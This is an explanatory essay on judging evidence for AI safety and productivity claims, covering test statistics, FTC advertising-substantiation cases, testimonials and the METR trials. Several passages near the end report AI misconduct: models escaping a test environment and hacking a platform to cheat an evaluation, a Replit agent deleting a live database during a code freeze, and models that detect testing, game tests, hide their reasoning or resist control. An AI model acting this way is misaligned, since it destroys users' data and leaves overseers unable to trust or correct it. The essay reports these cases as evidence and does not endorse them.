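The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The odds on the claim after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help design a weapon, and a reader gives the claim odds of 1 to 1. A red team (testers who act as attackers) tries to get such help and reports that it failed. Assume that the team would report success 90% of the time against a dangerous model and, through false alarms, 10% of the time against a safe one. It would then report failure 90% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds become 9 to 1, and the reader should now be 90% confident in the claim.

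Suppose the team's false alarm rate is 85%. The probability of a clean report is then 15% for a safe model and 10% for a dangerous one, a ratio of 1.5, so the reader's confidence rises only to 60%. Both teams catch a dangerous model 90% of the time. Kaur uses these illustrative rates to show that how often a test catches dangerous models means little without knowing how often it clears safe ones.

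The same calculation works for a fixed set of test prompts. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If one model fails once in 100 prompts and another once in 200, the safer model is about 14 times as likely to get through all 520 without a failure. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, it is only 1.3 times as likely. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are uninformative, since a test with no failures is good evidence about common failures, though nearly worthless for rare ones.

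The significance of a single failure depends on the claim being tested. In the first comparison, one failure in 520 prompts would still favor the safer model, because the other would fail about five times on average. But if the company had claimed that its model never gives such answers, one reproducible failure would refute that claim.

### The rule of three

If a model fails in a fraction *p* of uses, and the tests are independent, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 1% failure rate and 300 tests, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. Higher failure rates make a clean run even less likely, so 300 clean tests put an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. For *n* clean tests the limit is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The earlier 1-in-100 limit for a 300-patient drug trial comes from the same rule.

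The expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of uses, a calculation that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies to AI models. Across 10 million uses, which a popular product can reach quickly, a 1% rate means 100,000 failures. To bring the limit down to 100 failures, testers would need about 300,000 clean tests. Kaur's figures show how quickly the numbers grow:

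| True failure rate | Chance that 520 tests find nothing | Clean tests needed to rule the rate out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

The upper limit may be far above the best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a hypothetical new dye for medical scans that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%, even though the old dye harmed only 0.15% of patients. Starting from the old dye's record, the paper estimates the new dye's risk at 0.022%. Likewise, the tests could not rule out 100,000 failures, but the real number may be far lower. An AI developer can use the record of its earlier models to argue for a lower figure, but the strength of that argument depends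 on how closely the new model resembles them.

### When the arithmetic fails

The limit can also be too low. The rule assumes independent tests, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one version will probably handle the rest. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 300 tests count as about 88 independent tests under Kaur's correction, which raises the limit from 1% to about 3.4%. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has run only one test by this count.

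Companies don't always say what they counted. Kaur notes that Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported four bad results among 328 prompts, although the testers had sampled five answers to each prompt. Because users receive individual answers, the number of bad answers among the 1,640 is more relevant to them, but readers can't work it out.

The tests also have to resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another attack set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users. The benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. If a model fails mainly on requests that the tests don't cover, passing every test puts no upper bound on how often it fails in real use. The real questions came from ordinary users, though, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers type. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that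 could be used to check this.

Models that notice they are being tested create a worse problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the evaluation group Apollo Research, which found that Claude 4.6 often said it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence that the model was aligned, meaning that it had the goals and behavior its developers intended. Running thousands more tests of the same kind would have lowered the calculated limit without making it more believable.

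### Who has to prove what

Evidence about AI is often inconclusive, and the burden of proof determines who loses when it is. Inconclusive tests count against release if a company has to show that its model is safe, but in favor of release if a regulator has to show that the model is dangerous.

The burden of proof should fall on the company mainly because it has the model, the test records and the staff who ran the tests, so it can produce evidence most easily. It also chose what to claim. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article, draws a similar argument from a dissent by Judge Christopher Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, who reasoned that the party creating a risk often holds most of the information about it. A dissent isn't binding law, but the reasoning fits AI companies well. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)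 would also make developers demonstrate safety, and adds that governments must build the capacity to check what developers submit. Otherwise a company could meet its burden with a long document that nobody can assess.

Anthropic has accepted this burden at least once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 found no definitive proof that the model had reached the company's weapons-related thresholds. The company still applied stricter safeguards when it released the model because it could not rule out that further testing would find such proof.

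Critics also have a burden of proof. Someone who says a model can help build a weapon should have to show it, though one reproducible demonstration to a suitable reviewer would be enough.

A heavy burden of proof could protect the largest firms from competition. Running 300,000 tests costs a start-up about as much as it costs Google, but the start-up has far less revenue to pay for them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that safety cases from the developers of underlying models could ease the regulatory load on companies that build products with those models. That would help many small firms, but not one trying to train a powerful model of its own.

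The other serious drawback is delay. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) favors making developers prove safety, as other high-risk industries do. But it concedes that watertight proof may be impossible before developers train very advanced models, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Pauses would make people wait for the benefits of those models, possibly because of a danger that didn't exist.

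These objections are strongest against a single high standard for every product. Navaie would make the required evidence stricter as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse. A claim that a chatbot saves office workers time might need only a modest trial, while a claim that a model won't help terrorists needs far more evidence. The exact standard should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Kaur calculates that no benchmark of practical size can provide enough evidence about the rarest harms, so developers would have to rely on something else, such as tight limits on who can use the model.

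A company can also reduce its burden of proof by claiming less. Vishwarupe and colleagues would require this of researchers who can't show their evidence even to confidential reviewers. A small firm's own records can't support the claim "Our model is safe," but they can support "We ran 300 independent tests and saw no failures, so the failure rate on tests like these is probably below 1%."

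## What a seller must be able to prove before making a claim

Before a company makes a factual claim about its product in US advertising, it must have evidence for the claim. This has been the law for half a century. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, treats an unsupported claim as a violation even if the claim turns out to be true. The rule also covers AI products, and the FTC has used it against several AI companies.

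### A reasonable basis

The rule comes from a 1972 case in which the FTC decided that Pfizer had needed a "reasonable basis" before it advertised that one of its products would anesthetize the nerves in sunburned skin. BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021) quotes the FTC's reasoning that a consumer "should not be compelled to enter into an economic gamble" to find out whether a product works.

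How much evidence a company needs depends on what are now called the Pfizer factors:

- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of gathering the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

A later FTC policy statement (1984) explains why a true claim can still be deceptive. An objective claim implies that the company has good reason to believe it, and buyers would rely on it less if they knew the company was guessing. Later evidence may persuade the FTC to drop a case or write a narrower order, but it doesn't excuse the company for having had none when it advertised. An AI developer that announces a result at launch and runs the tests a month later has broken the rule.

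For some AI safety claims the factors conflict, because the rare failures that would do the most harm are also the most expensive to rule out. Expert opinion doesn't yet settle the matter. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for evidence about AI performance were still being developed.

### When the advertisement mentions proof

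A company needs stronger evidence when it tells buyers that its claim has been proven. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., described the levels of evidence required in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015), a case about pomegranate juice. The AI examples in this table are invented.

| What the advertisement conveys | Evidence the company must hold | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| The product works | A reasonable basis, judged by the six factors | "Our filter blocks malicious prompts" |
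| A particular kind of evidence shows that it works | That evidence | "Three outside laboratories found that our filter blocks 99% of malicious prompts" |
| Science has established that it works | Enough to satisfy the relevant scientific community | "Our filter is scientifically proven" |

The FTC judges an advertisement by the overall impression it leaves on reasonable consumers, including what it implies. POM had called some of its studies "preliminary" or "promising", but the FTC decided that these words didn't offset glowing descriptions of the results, though a plain statement that the evidence was inconclusive might have. A company can also describe a study in enough detail for readers to judge it themselves, without implying that it proves anything. This gives companies a reason to disclose their methods, since they can then mention a modest test without meeting the standard for scientific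 proof.

For health and safety claims, the FTC generally expects "competent and reliable scientific evidence". This means tests or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The evidence must also support the claim when considered alongside everything else known on the subject.

### The pomegranate juice case

POM and its owners spent more than $35 million on research and sponsored over a hundred studies. In one, ten patients with narrowed neck arteries drank pomegranate juice for a year while nine others did not. A measure of arterial plaque fell by up to 30% in the patients who drank the juice and rose by 9% in the others. Two larger randomized trials, with 73 and 289 patients, then found no significant difference. POM kept advertising the 30% figure without mentioning these trials, including in a $1 million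 campaign in 2008 and 2009.

POM was selective about measures as well as studies. In a trial on erectile dysfunction, researchers used an established 15-question survey and a single question that nobody had validated. The survey showed no meaningful effect (p = 0.72, so a difference at least that large would turn up 72% of the time if the juice did nothing). POM advertised only the result from the single question, which came close to the usual 0.05 cutoff (p = 0.058).

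The FTC found the advertisements deceptive and required POM to have at least two randomized, controlled trials before claiming that its products treat or prevent any disease. The court upheld the finding and the requirement for one trial, but struck down the blanket requirement for two. Under the First Amendment, the FTC had to show a reasonable fit between its order and its goal of preventing deception. Its own experts had testified that heart disease claims needed two trials, but that one could be enough for the other two conditions. Judge Srinivasan also pointed out that the order would bar claims backed by a single large, excellent trial and much supporting research, which could deny consumers useful and truthful information. The FTC may still require two trials where it can justify them.

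The number of trials needed depends on the claim, and POM's main offense was hiding contrary results, so "one trial" is the wrong lesson to draw for AI.

### Testimonials in advertising

The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), usually called the Endorsement Guides, explain how the agency applies the law to praise from customers, experts and organizations. They aren't binding rules, so the FTC has to show in each case that an advertisement broke the law.

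Under the Guides, a testimonial doesn't prove that a product works, so an advertiser that uses one needs the same evidence as if it had made the claim itself. In one example, reproduced by LegalFix, a brochure for a baldness treatment consists entirely of testimonials from happy customers, and the seller still needs scientific evidence that the product grows hair.

A testimonial also implies that other buyers can expect similar results. If the featured customer did unusually well, the advertiser must disclose what buyers can generally expect. Advertisers could once protect themselves by adding "results not typical", but the American Bar Association's *Advertising Claim Substantiation Handbook* (2017) notes that the FTC has withdrawn that protection. If readers took the Mozilla engineer's praise for Mythos 5.2 to mean that other software teams would see similar gains, Anthropic would need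 evidence that they do, or would have to disclose the typical gain.

Advertisers must disclose ties to an endorser that could affect how much readers trust the endorsement, unless readers would expect those ties anyway. Payment is the obvious example, but for AI companies, free credits, an investment or a business partnership could matter just as much.

### Workado's 98 percent

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text that it claimed was 98% accurate and drew on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, and that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose content. Workado's customers were mostly submitting marketing copy.

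The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said Workado's detector "did no better than a coin toss", which may be unfair. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) gives 53% as the share of non-academic, AI-generated text that the model classified correctly. A coin toss would also flag half of all human writing, and the FTC gave no false-alarm rate in either document. A detector that caught 53% of AI text and wrongly flagged only 2% of human text would be far better than a coin toss. The advertised claim fails even if the detector was that good, because Workado had promised 98% accuracy across all types of AI-generated text.

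Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 bars it from making claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence, both when it first makes the claim and each time it repeats it. The order also lists the records it must keep:

| Records Workado must keep | What they could reveal about a claim of 98% accuracy |
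|---|---|
| Test protocols, any changes to them, and the reasons for the methods and metrics | Whether the company changed the test to get a better score |
| The test data, its sources and the mix of categories | How much of the text was human-written, and what kind it was |
| Steps taken to keep training and test data apart | Whether the model had already seen the test material |
| Reasons why the data suits the expected uses | Whether anyone tested marketing copy |
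| Statistical analyses, including preliminary ones | How often the tool missed AI text and how often it accused human writers |
| Tests, complaints and other evidence against the claim | Whether the company knew of worse results |

The list would suit almost any AI capability claim. The FTC can require Workado to produce records within ten days, and the order normally lasts 20 years. Workado paid nothing, but each future violation of the order could cost it up to $53,088. It also had to email its customers about the settlement.

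However, buyers don't get to see the records. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing. The second group also wanted Workado to publish how effective the tool was on its website. The FTC declined, saying that the ban on unsupported claims was enough protection. The agency's earlier analysis had described a duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The order doesn't include that duty, although its definitions refer to a provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence".

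### Other AI cases

Three other FTC cases from 2024 involved different gaps in the evidence. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias, an absolute claim that the FTC said the company couldn't support. Evolv promised schools and other venues that its scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless items, a claim that requires evidence about both missed weapons and false alarms.

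The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors in a similar way. According to an overview on the legal news site Mondaq, the SEC began bringing cases in 2024 against investment advisers that had misrepresented their use of AI. Its Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit has since made such cases a priority, and shareholders have also filed class actions.

### Enforcement in 2026

The change of administration in 2025 narrowed the FTC's approach to AI but didn't end these cases. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the agency to review its past orders and seek to modify or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". A month later the FTC voted 3–0 to finalize the Workado order. In December it set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate customer reviews. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that the complaint had alleged only that Rytr's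 users might deceive people, not that Rytr itself had.

The FTC still pursues false claims about what AI can do. Mondaq counts more than a dozen such cases in 2025, and many of the recent ones concern claims made to other businesses. In one group of cases, companies advertised an AI service that they said targeted ads using conversations overheard by people's devices. The FTC alleged that they were reselling email lists. The largest company agreed to pay $880,000.

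In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. Under it, a company could break the law by misrepresenting how likely its chatbot is to give wrong answers, though a wrong answer wouldn't by itself be a violation. The policy would apply to the largest developers as much as to a small firm like Workado.

The advertising industry also polices itself through the National Advertising Division, part of BBB National Programs. The division's recommendations are not legally binding, though regulators and lawyers cite them. It has objected when AI companies advertised unreleased features as available, staged misleading demonstrations, or based productivity claims on users' impressions instead of measurements.

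### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the outside evaluator both companies had used to examine safety incidents (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The subpoenas ask for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Investigators could use these documents to compare what the companies told customers about their safeguards with the companies' own records.

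On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told Axios people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. The investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law, and as of November 4 the FTC had taken no formal action against either company and had given no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

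Eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws on the day the subpoenas went out. Most of the allegations concern harm to children and other vulnerable users, but Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. If the testing allegation reaches trial, a court may have to decide what "adequate" means, which no federal standard currently defines. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that the states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices.

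### Where advertising law runs out

These lawsuits are unusual because regulators have mostly applied the law to small companies and ordinary product claims, and rarely to a leading developer's statement that its model is safe. One obstacle is that the law covers a misleading claim only if it matters to buyers' decisions. A customer choosing a coding assistant may not care whether the model is close to automating AI research, even if everyone else has reason to. Investors probably do care, and Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for automated research. A developer could also argue that a system card is a research report and not an advertisement, though that argument is weaker if its sales staff quote the card to customers.

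The law also does little about vague language. The FTC requires evidence for objective claims, including implied ones, but a statement like "we take safety seriously" is hard to prove false, so a company that publishes a precise failure rate takes on more legal risk than one that offers only reassurance. Some states have therefore begun to regulate frontier developers' safety statements directly.

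Another weakness is that an advertiser can publish a claim and wait to see whether anyone challenges it, whereas a drug company needs approval before it sells a drug. The FTC normally asks for evidence in private, so the public may never learn that a claim had no evidence behind it. This is tolerable for claims about a text detector, whose customers can get a refund or switch to another product, but much less so for claims about a model that could help someone cause a disaster.

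Buyers can still use the rule. A hospital or bank can ask an AI vendor, in writing, what evidence it held on the day it made a claim. The vendor may have good reasons to keep some of the evidence confidential, but it can't reasonably say it needs months to gather it, because the law required it to have that evidence before it advertised.

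## Weighing testimonials and anecdotes

Advertising law doesn't accept a testimonial as proof that a product works, but buyers and journalists often have little else to go on in the first weeks after an AI company releases a model. Praise for a new model can mislead even though most of the people who give it are probably sincere. In a few situations, however, a single report is enough to settle a question.

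### Why sincere praise can mislead

Suppose 10,000 people use an AI product that has no effect on their work on average. Their results will still vary, because some of them had easier projects that month or better colleagues. If the results follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of users, or roughly 230 people, will by chance do at least two standard deviations better than average. The company could fill a website with their sincere praise. About as many users will do at least two standard deviations worse, but the company has no reason to quote them.

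Now suppose the product does help, by half a standard deviation on average. About 670 of the 10,000 users will then pass the same mark. The company could fill its website with testimonials either way, so the likelihood ratio for a page of chosen quotations is close to 1, and the page should barely change a reader's mind. The proportion of delighted users is much more informative, since it is about three times what chance would produce. A company that surveys a random sample of its customers and publishes all the answers therefore provides real evidence.

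Testimonials can be a biased sample even if the company doesn't choose them. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) compared 1,901 Amazon reviews of weight-loss and fertility treatments with clinical trial results. The paper points out that a useless or even harmful treatment can keep its good reputation if people who improve are more inclined to talk about it than people who get worse.

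Testimonials can also mislead because of timing. People tend to see a doctor when their symptoms are worse than usual, so they will probably be closer to normal at the next visit whether or not the treatment did anything. *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* describes this effect, called regression to the mean. Similarly, a software team that normally fixes about 50 bugs a month, with large random swings, might buy an AI tool after a month when it fixed only 35. If it fixes 50 the next month, its manager will see a 43% improvement that would have happened anyway. The manager can check this by looking at what happened after bad months before the team had the tool. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* suggests this kind of comparison, or one with a control group.

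Users also expect AI to save time, and experience doesn't necessarily correct them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people on small tasks such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medalist. People predicted that a chatbot would save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task. When the researchers randomly assigned other people to work with or without the chatbot, the difference was only 7.5 seconds, which could have been due to chance. On the easier tasks, the chatbot made people 10 seconds slower.

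In another of the studies, people who had just used the chatbot believed more strongly that it saved time than people who had worked alone did. All the tasks took under five minutes, so the results are weak evidence about an AI agent that programs for hours. But people found the work less effortful with the chatbot, and they could easily remember an easier task as a faster one.

Payment can influence a testimonial, and so can privileged access. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic limited its new Mythos model to eleven launch partners and about forty other organizations that maintain critical infrastructure. Partners in such a program can try things that nobody else can, so their accounts may be the best available. But outsiders can't repeat their tests, and partners may worry that criticizing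 the model in public would jeopardize their access to the next one.

### What users feel and what trials measure

Someone who says AI made them faster is comparing how long their work took with how long they imagine it would have taken without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial in which METR tested how well people make this comparison.

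Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the programmer could use AI on each task. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

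| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecasting | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting | 38% less |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more (confidence interval 2% to 39% more) |

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged what the tool contributed. Each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so like ordinary users, they never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

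The trial is evidence about self-reports. It doesn't show how AI affects programmers now, because it used tools from early 2025, which have since improved enormously. Even at the time, Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing from the trial's developers, who knew their large, mature projects unusually well.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Michels and colleagues mistook the returning developers' result, which METR wrote as −18%, for a continued slowdown.

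METR considers these figures very weak evidence and thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the developers and tasks most likely to show them were underrepresented in the trial. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without it. Testimonials have the opposite bias, since they overrepresent enthusiasts. Some developers in the trial also struggled to say how long each task took because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

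METR is considering running shorter, better-paid experiments and giving all developers the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all of their tasks or none of them. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more value they produced were only 1.4 to 2 times. Both can be true if some of the work AI speeds up has little value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would otherwise have taken days, but that nobody would have thought worth the time without AI.

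METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It was able to examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. It believed that a third person's AI agents were doing an impressive amount of work, but suspected that the gain was in quantity. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them better calibrated, or they may have overcorrected.

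The same tendency appears across research on AI coding assistants. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, classified 167 findings on productivity. Of the findings based on people's perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 54.5% of those based on objective measures. The comparison is rough because it mixes different studies, some of which contributed several findings. Survey wording may explain part of the gap. If a survey asks whether people agree that AI improved their productivity, those who became slower can only disagree, just like those who noticed no change. More than half of the objective findings were still positive, so it makes sense to discount users' reports of a gain without dismissing them.

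A seller can also run its own trial. Figma, which makes design software, tested its AI tool Figma Make on 50 product designers and 50 product managers, and had an outside research firm recruit them and supervise the sessions. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with the tool finished about 20% faster, counting only those who completed the tasks. Most of the gain came from product managers. The designers, who are Figma's core customers, showed no statistically significant time saving overall. The researchers work for Figma, and leaving out people who didn't finish could bias the comparison. Still, a buyer learns more, including which employees might benefit, from this trial than from a page of testimonials.

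### When one case is enough

Some effects are large enough to see without a trial. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) describes a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The mother closed the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came loose.

Glasziou and colleagues quantify this by comparing how often beads come out with and without the treatment. If a bead had been stuck for two hours, it stayed put for 720 ten-second periods, then came out within ten seconds of treatment. They count half a removal in the earlier 720 periods, to avoid dividing by zero, and get a ratio of 1 ÷ (0.5/720), or 1,440. They suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a ratio above 10 very probably reflects a real effect if the probability of getting such a difference by chance is below 1%. Non-randomized evidence misled doctors about hormone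 replacement therapy and beta-carotene, where the ratios were only around 2.

They also warn that 1,440 is probably too high, because people tend to report successes and leave out failures. In the one series of cases they found, the technique worked for 15 of 19 children.

Most claims about AI and productivity involve a threefold improvement or less, and anecdotes easily mislead about effects of that size. A single anecdote can be stronger evidence when it describes a feat nobody had managed before. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with an unreleased version of Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859, so nobody needs a control group to conclude that the AI made a difference.

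A single report can also settle whether a product caused a particular injury. *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (Aronson and Hauben, 2006) identifies four kinds of report that can establish that a drug harmed a patient, and compares them to evidence at a crime scene. The AI examples in this table are invented.

| What the report shows | Drug example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| The culprit is at the scene | A kidney stone consists of the drug | Logs show an agent's own account deleting the files |
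| The damage has a distinctive location or pattern | Tissue dies where a cancer drug leaked from a vein | A chatbot reveals a password stored only in its hidden instructions |
| A test recreates the harm | Skin reacts to the drug combined with ultraviolet light | The same model gives the same dangerous answer again |
| The harmful agent matches the product | A patient's infection matches the microbe in a live vaccine | Code on a victim's computer matches code in the model's output log |

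A kidney stone that contains only a little of the suspected drug may have formed for another reason, and a log showing that an AI agent was running when data was deleted doesn't prove that the agent deleted it. Even a definitive case shows only that the harm happened, and working out how often it happens requires other data.

### Why a report of harm can justify an investigation

Many reports of harm are much weaker than these but still deserve a response, while equally weak praise does not. One reason is that ignoring a true report of harm can be far more expensive than checking a false one. Suppose a nurse reports that an AI tool recommended a dangerous dose, and the hospital thinks there is a 5% chance that the tool was at fault. Checking would cost $20,000, and an uncorrected fault would cost $2 million. Ignoring the report therefore has an expected cost of $100,000, five times the cost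 of checking. By contrast, a 5% chance that a product works as well as a customer says does not justify buying it.

A report of harm only has to show that something happened once, while a buyer reading a testimonial wants to know what usually happens.

Reports of harm also usually reach the public through different people than testimonials do. *Weighing up the evidence used by direct-to-consumer stem cell businesses* contrasts testimonials, which clinics pick to make themselves look good, with medical case reports of patients who suffered after treatment. An AI company likewise decides which praise to publish and has little reason to publicize complaints. But the people who complain can have their own motives. They may be competing with the company, suing it, or blaming the AI for their own mistake.

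A company's admission about its own models is much harder to dismiss. OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI had little apparent reason to invent this.

In July 2025 an AI agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to make changes. Other customers had good reason to check immediately whether an agent could delete their data too. An investigator would need the logs, the agent's permissions and the model version to find out what went wrong, and could then try to reproduce the failure on a copy of the system.

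Even many incident reports can't show how common such failures are, because a popular product will attract more reports even if it is safer. A systematic search is better for that. Michels and colleagues cite an October 2025 scan by the security company Escape.tech of about 1,400 applications that people had built largely by prompting AI. It found 2,038 serious vulnerabilities, or about one and a half per application.

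A weak report of harm therefore justifies a check, and sometimes an easy precaution such as removing an agent's permission to delete data, but not the conclusion that the product is dangerous. Aronson and Hauben note that researchers verify only a minority of anecdotal reports about drugs, and the rest remain suspicions.

### Launch-day quotations and demonstrations

The Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding Firefox flaws. Although that gain is modest, software bugs are much easier to count than feelings of productivity, and Mozilla could report how many each version found, in which code and with how much computing time. A customer who calls a model "transformative" gives the reader nothing comparable to check. Mozilla's comparison may have understated the newer version's ability if the older one had already found the easy bugs.

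Launch-day customers have also had little time to discover problems. In February 2024 the payments company Klarna said its AI had replaced the equivalent of 700 full-time customer service agents. Fifteen months later it conceded that quality had fallen and began rehiring. Klarna may well have believed its original claim, but some problems take months to appear.

A genuine demonstration can still leave out what matters most. The creator of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, said they hadn't written any of its code. The site worked, so it showed that AI could build one. But in February 2026 the security firm Wiz found that the site's unprotected database exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens, which work much like passwords. Visitors could see that the site ran, but not that it was insecure. Safety demonstrations have the same limitation, since a model that refuses a dangerous request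 on stage may answer a rephrased version.

### What insiders can establish

Employees see models and test results that outsiders don't. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' strongest internal models were safe to release. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says the report drew on more than two dozen sources. Their two main concerns were that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for passing tests, can teach them to game the tests and bypass their restrictions, and that models were increasingly hiding their reasoning. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that sources described tests in which the systems had become difficult or at times impossible to control. Some insiders wanted training to stop, while others thought the problems were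 fixable.

This is good evidence that people who know these models have serious doubts about them. It is weaker evidence of how widespread the doubts are, because two dozen people are a small fraction of the two companies' employees, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But a model escaping control in a test would matter regardless of how many employees are worried.

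It helps to separate what insiders saw from what they predict. If someone says that a model gave its monitors a misleading explanation, there should be a record of the test. A researcher's statement to Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully" was a forecast, and outsiders can assess the reasoning behind it. Some employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety. They may know their bosses well, but this is a judgment about character that a test log can't confirm.

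Insiders can gain or lose by warning about AI. In a September Axios article, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) describes widespread distrust of warnings from within the industry. Anthropic was preparing to raise an expected $100 billion from investors, and critics suspected that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies would preserve their lead. Warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its abilities. Individual employees have more to lose, though. Many own shares that bad news could make less valuable, and they could lose their jobs, as in the OpenAI dismissals linked to contact with evaluators. These risks are a good reason to stay anonymous, but anonymity means readers must rely on Axios to have checked who its sources are and what they could have known.

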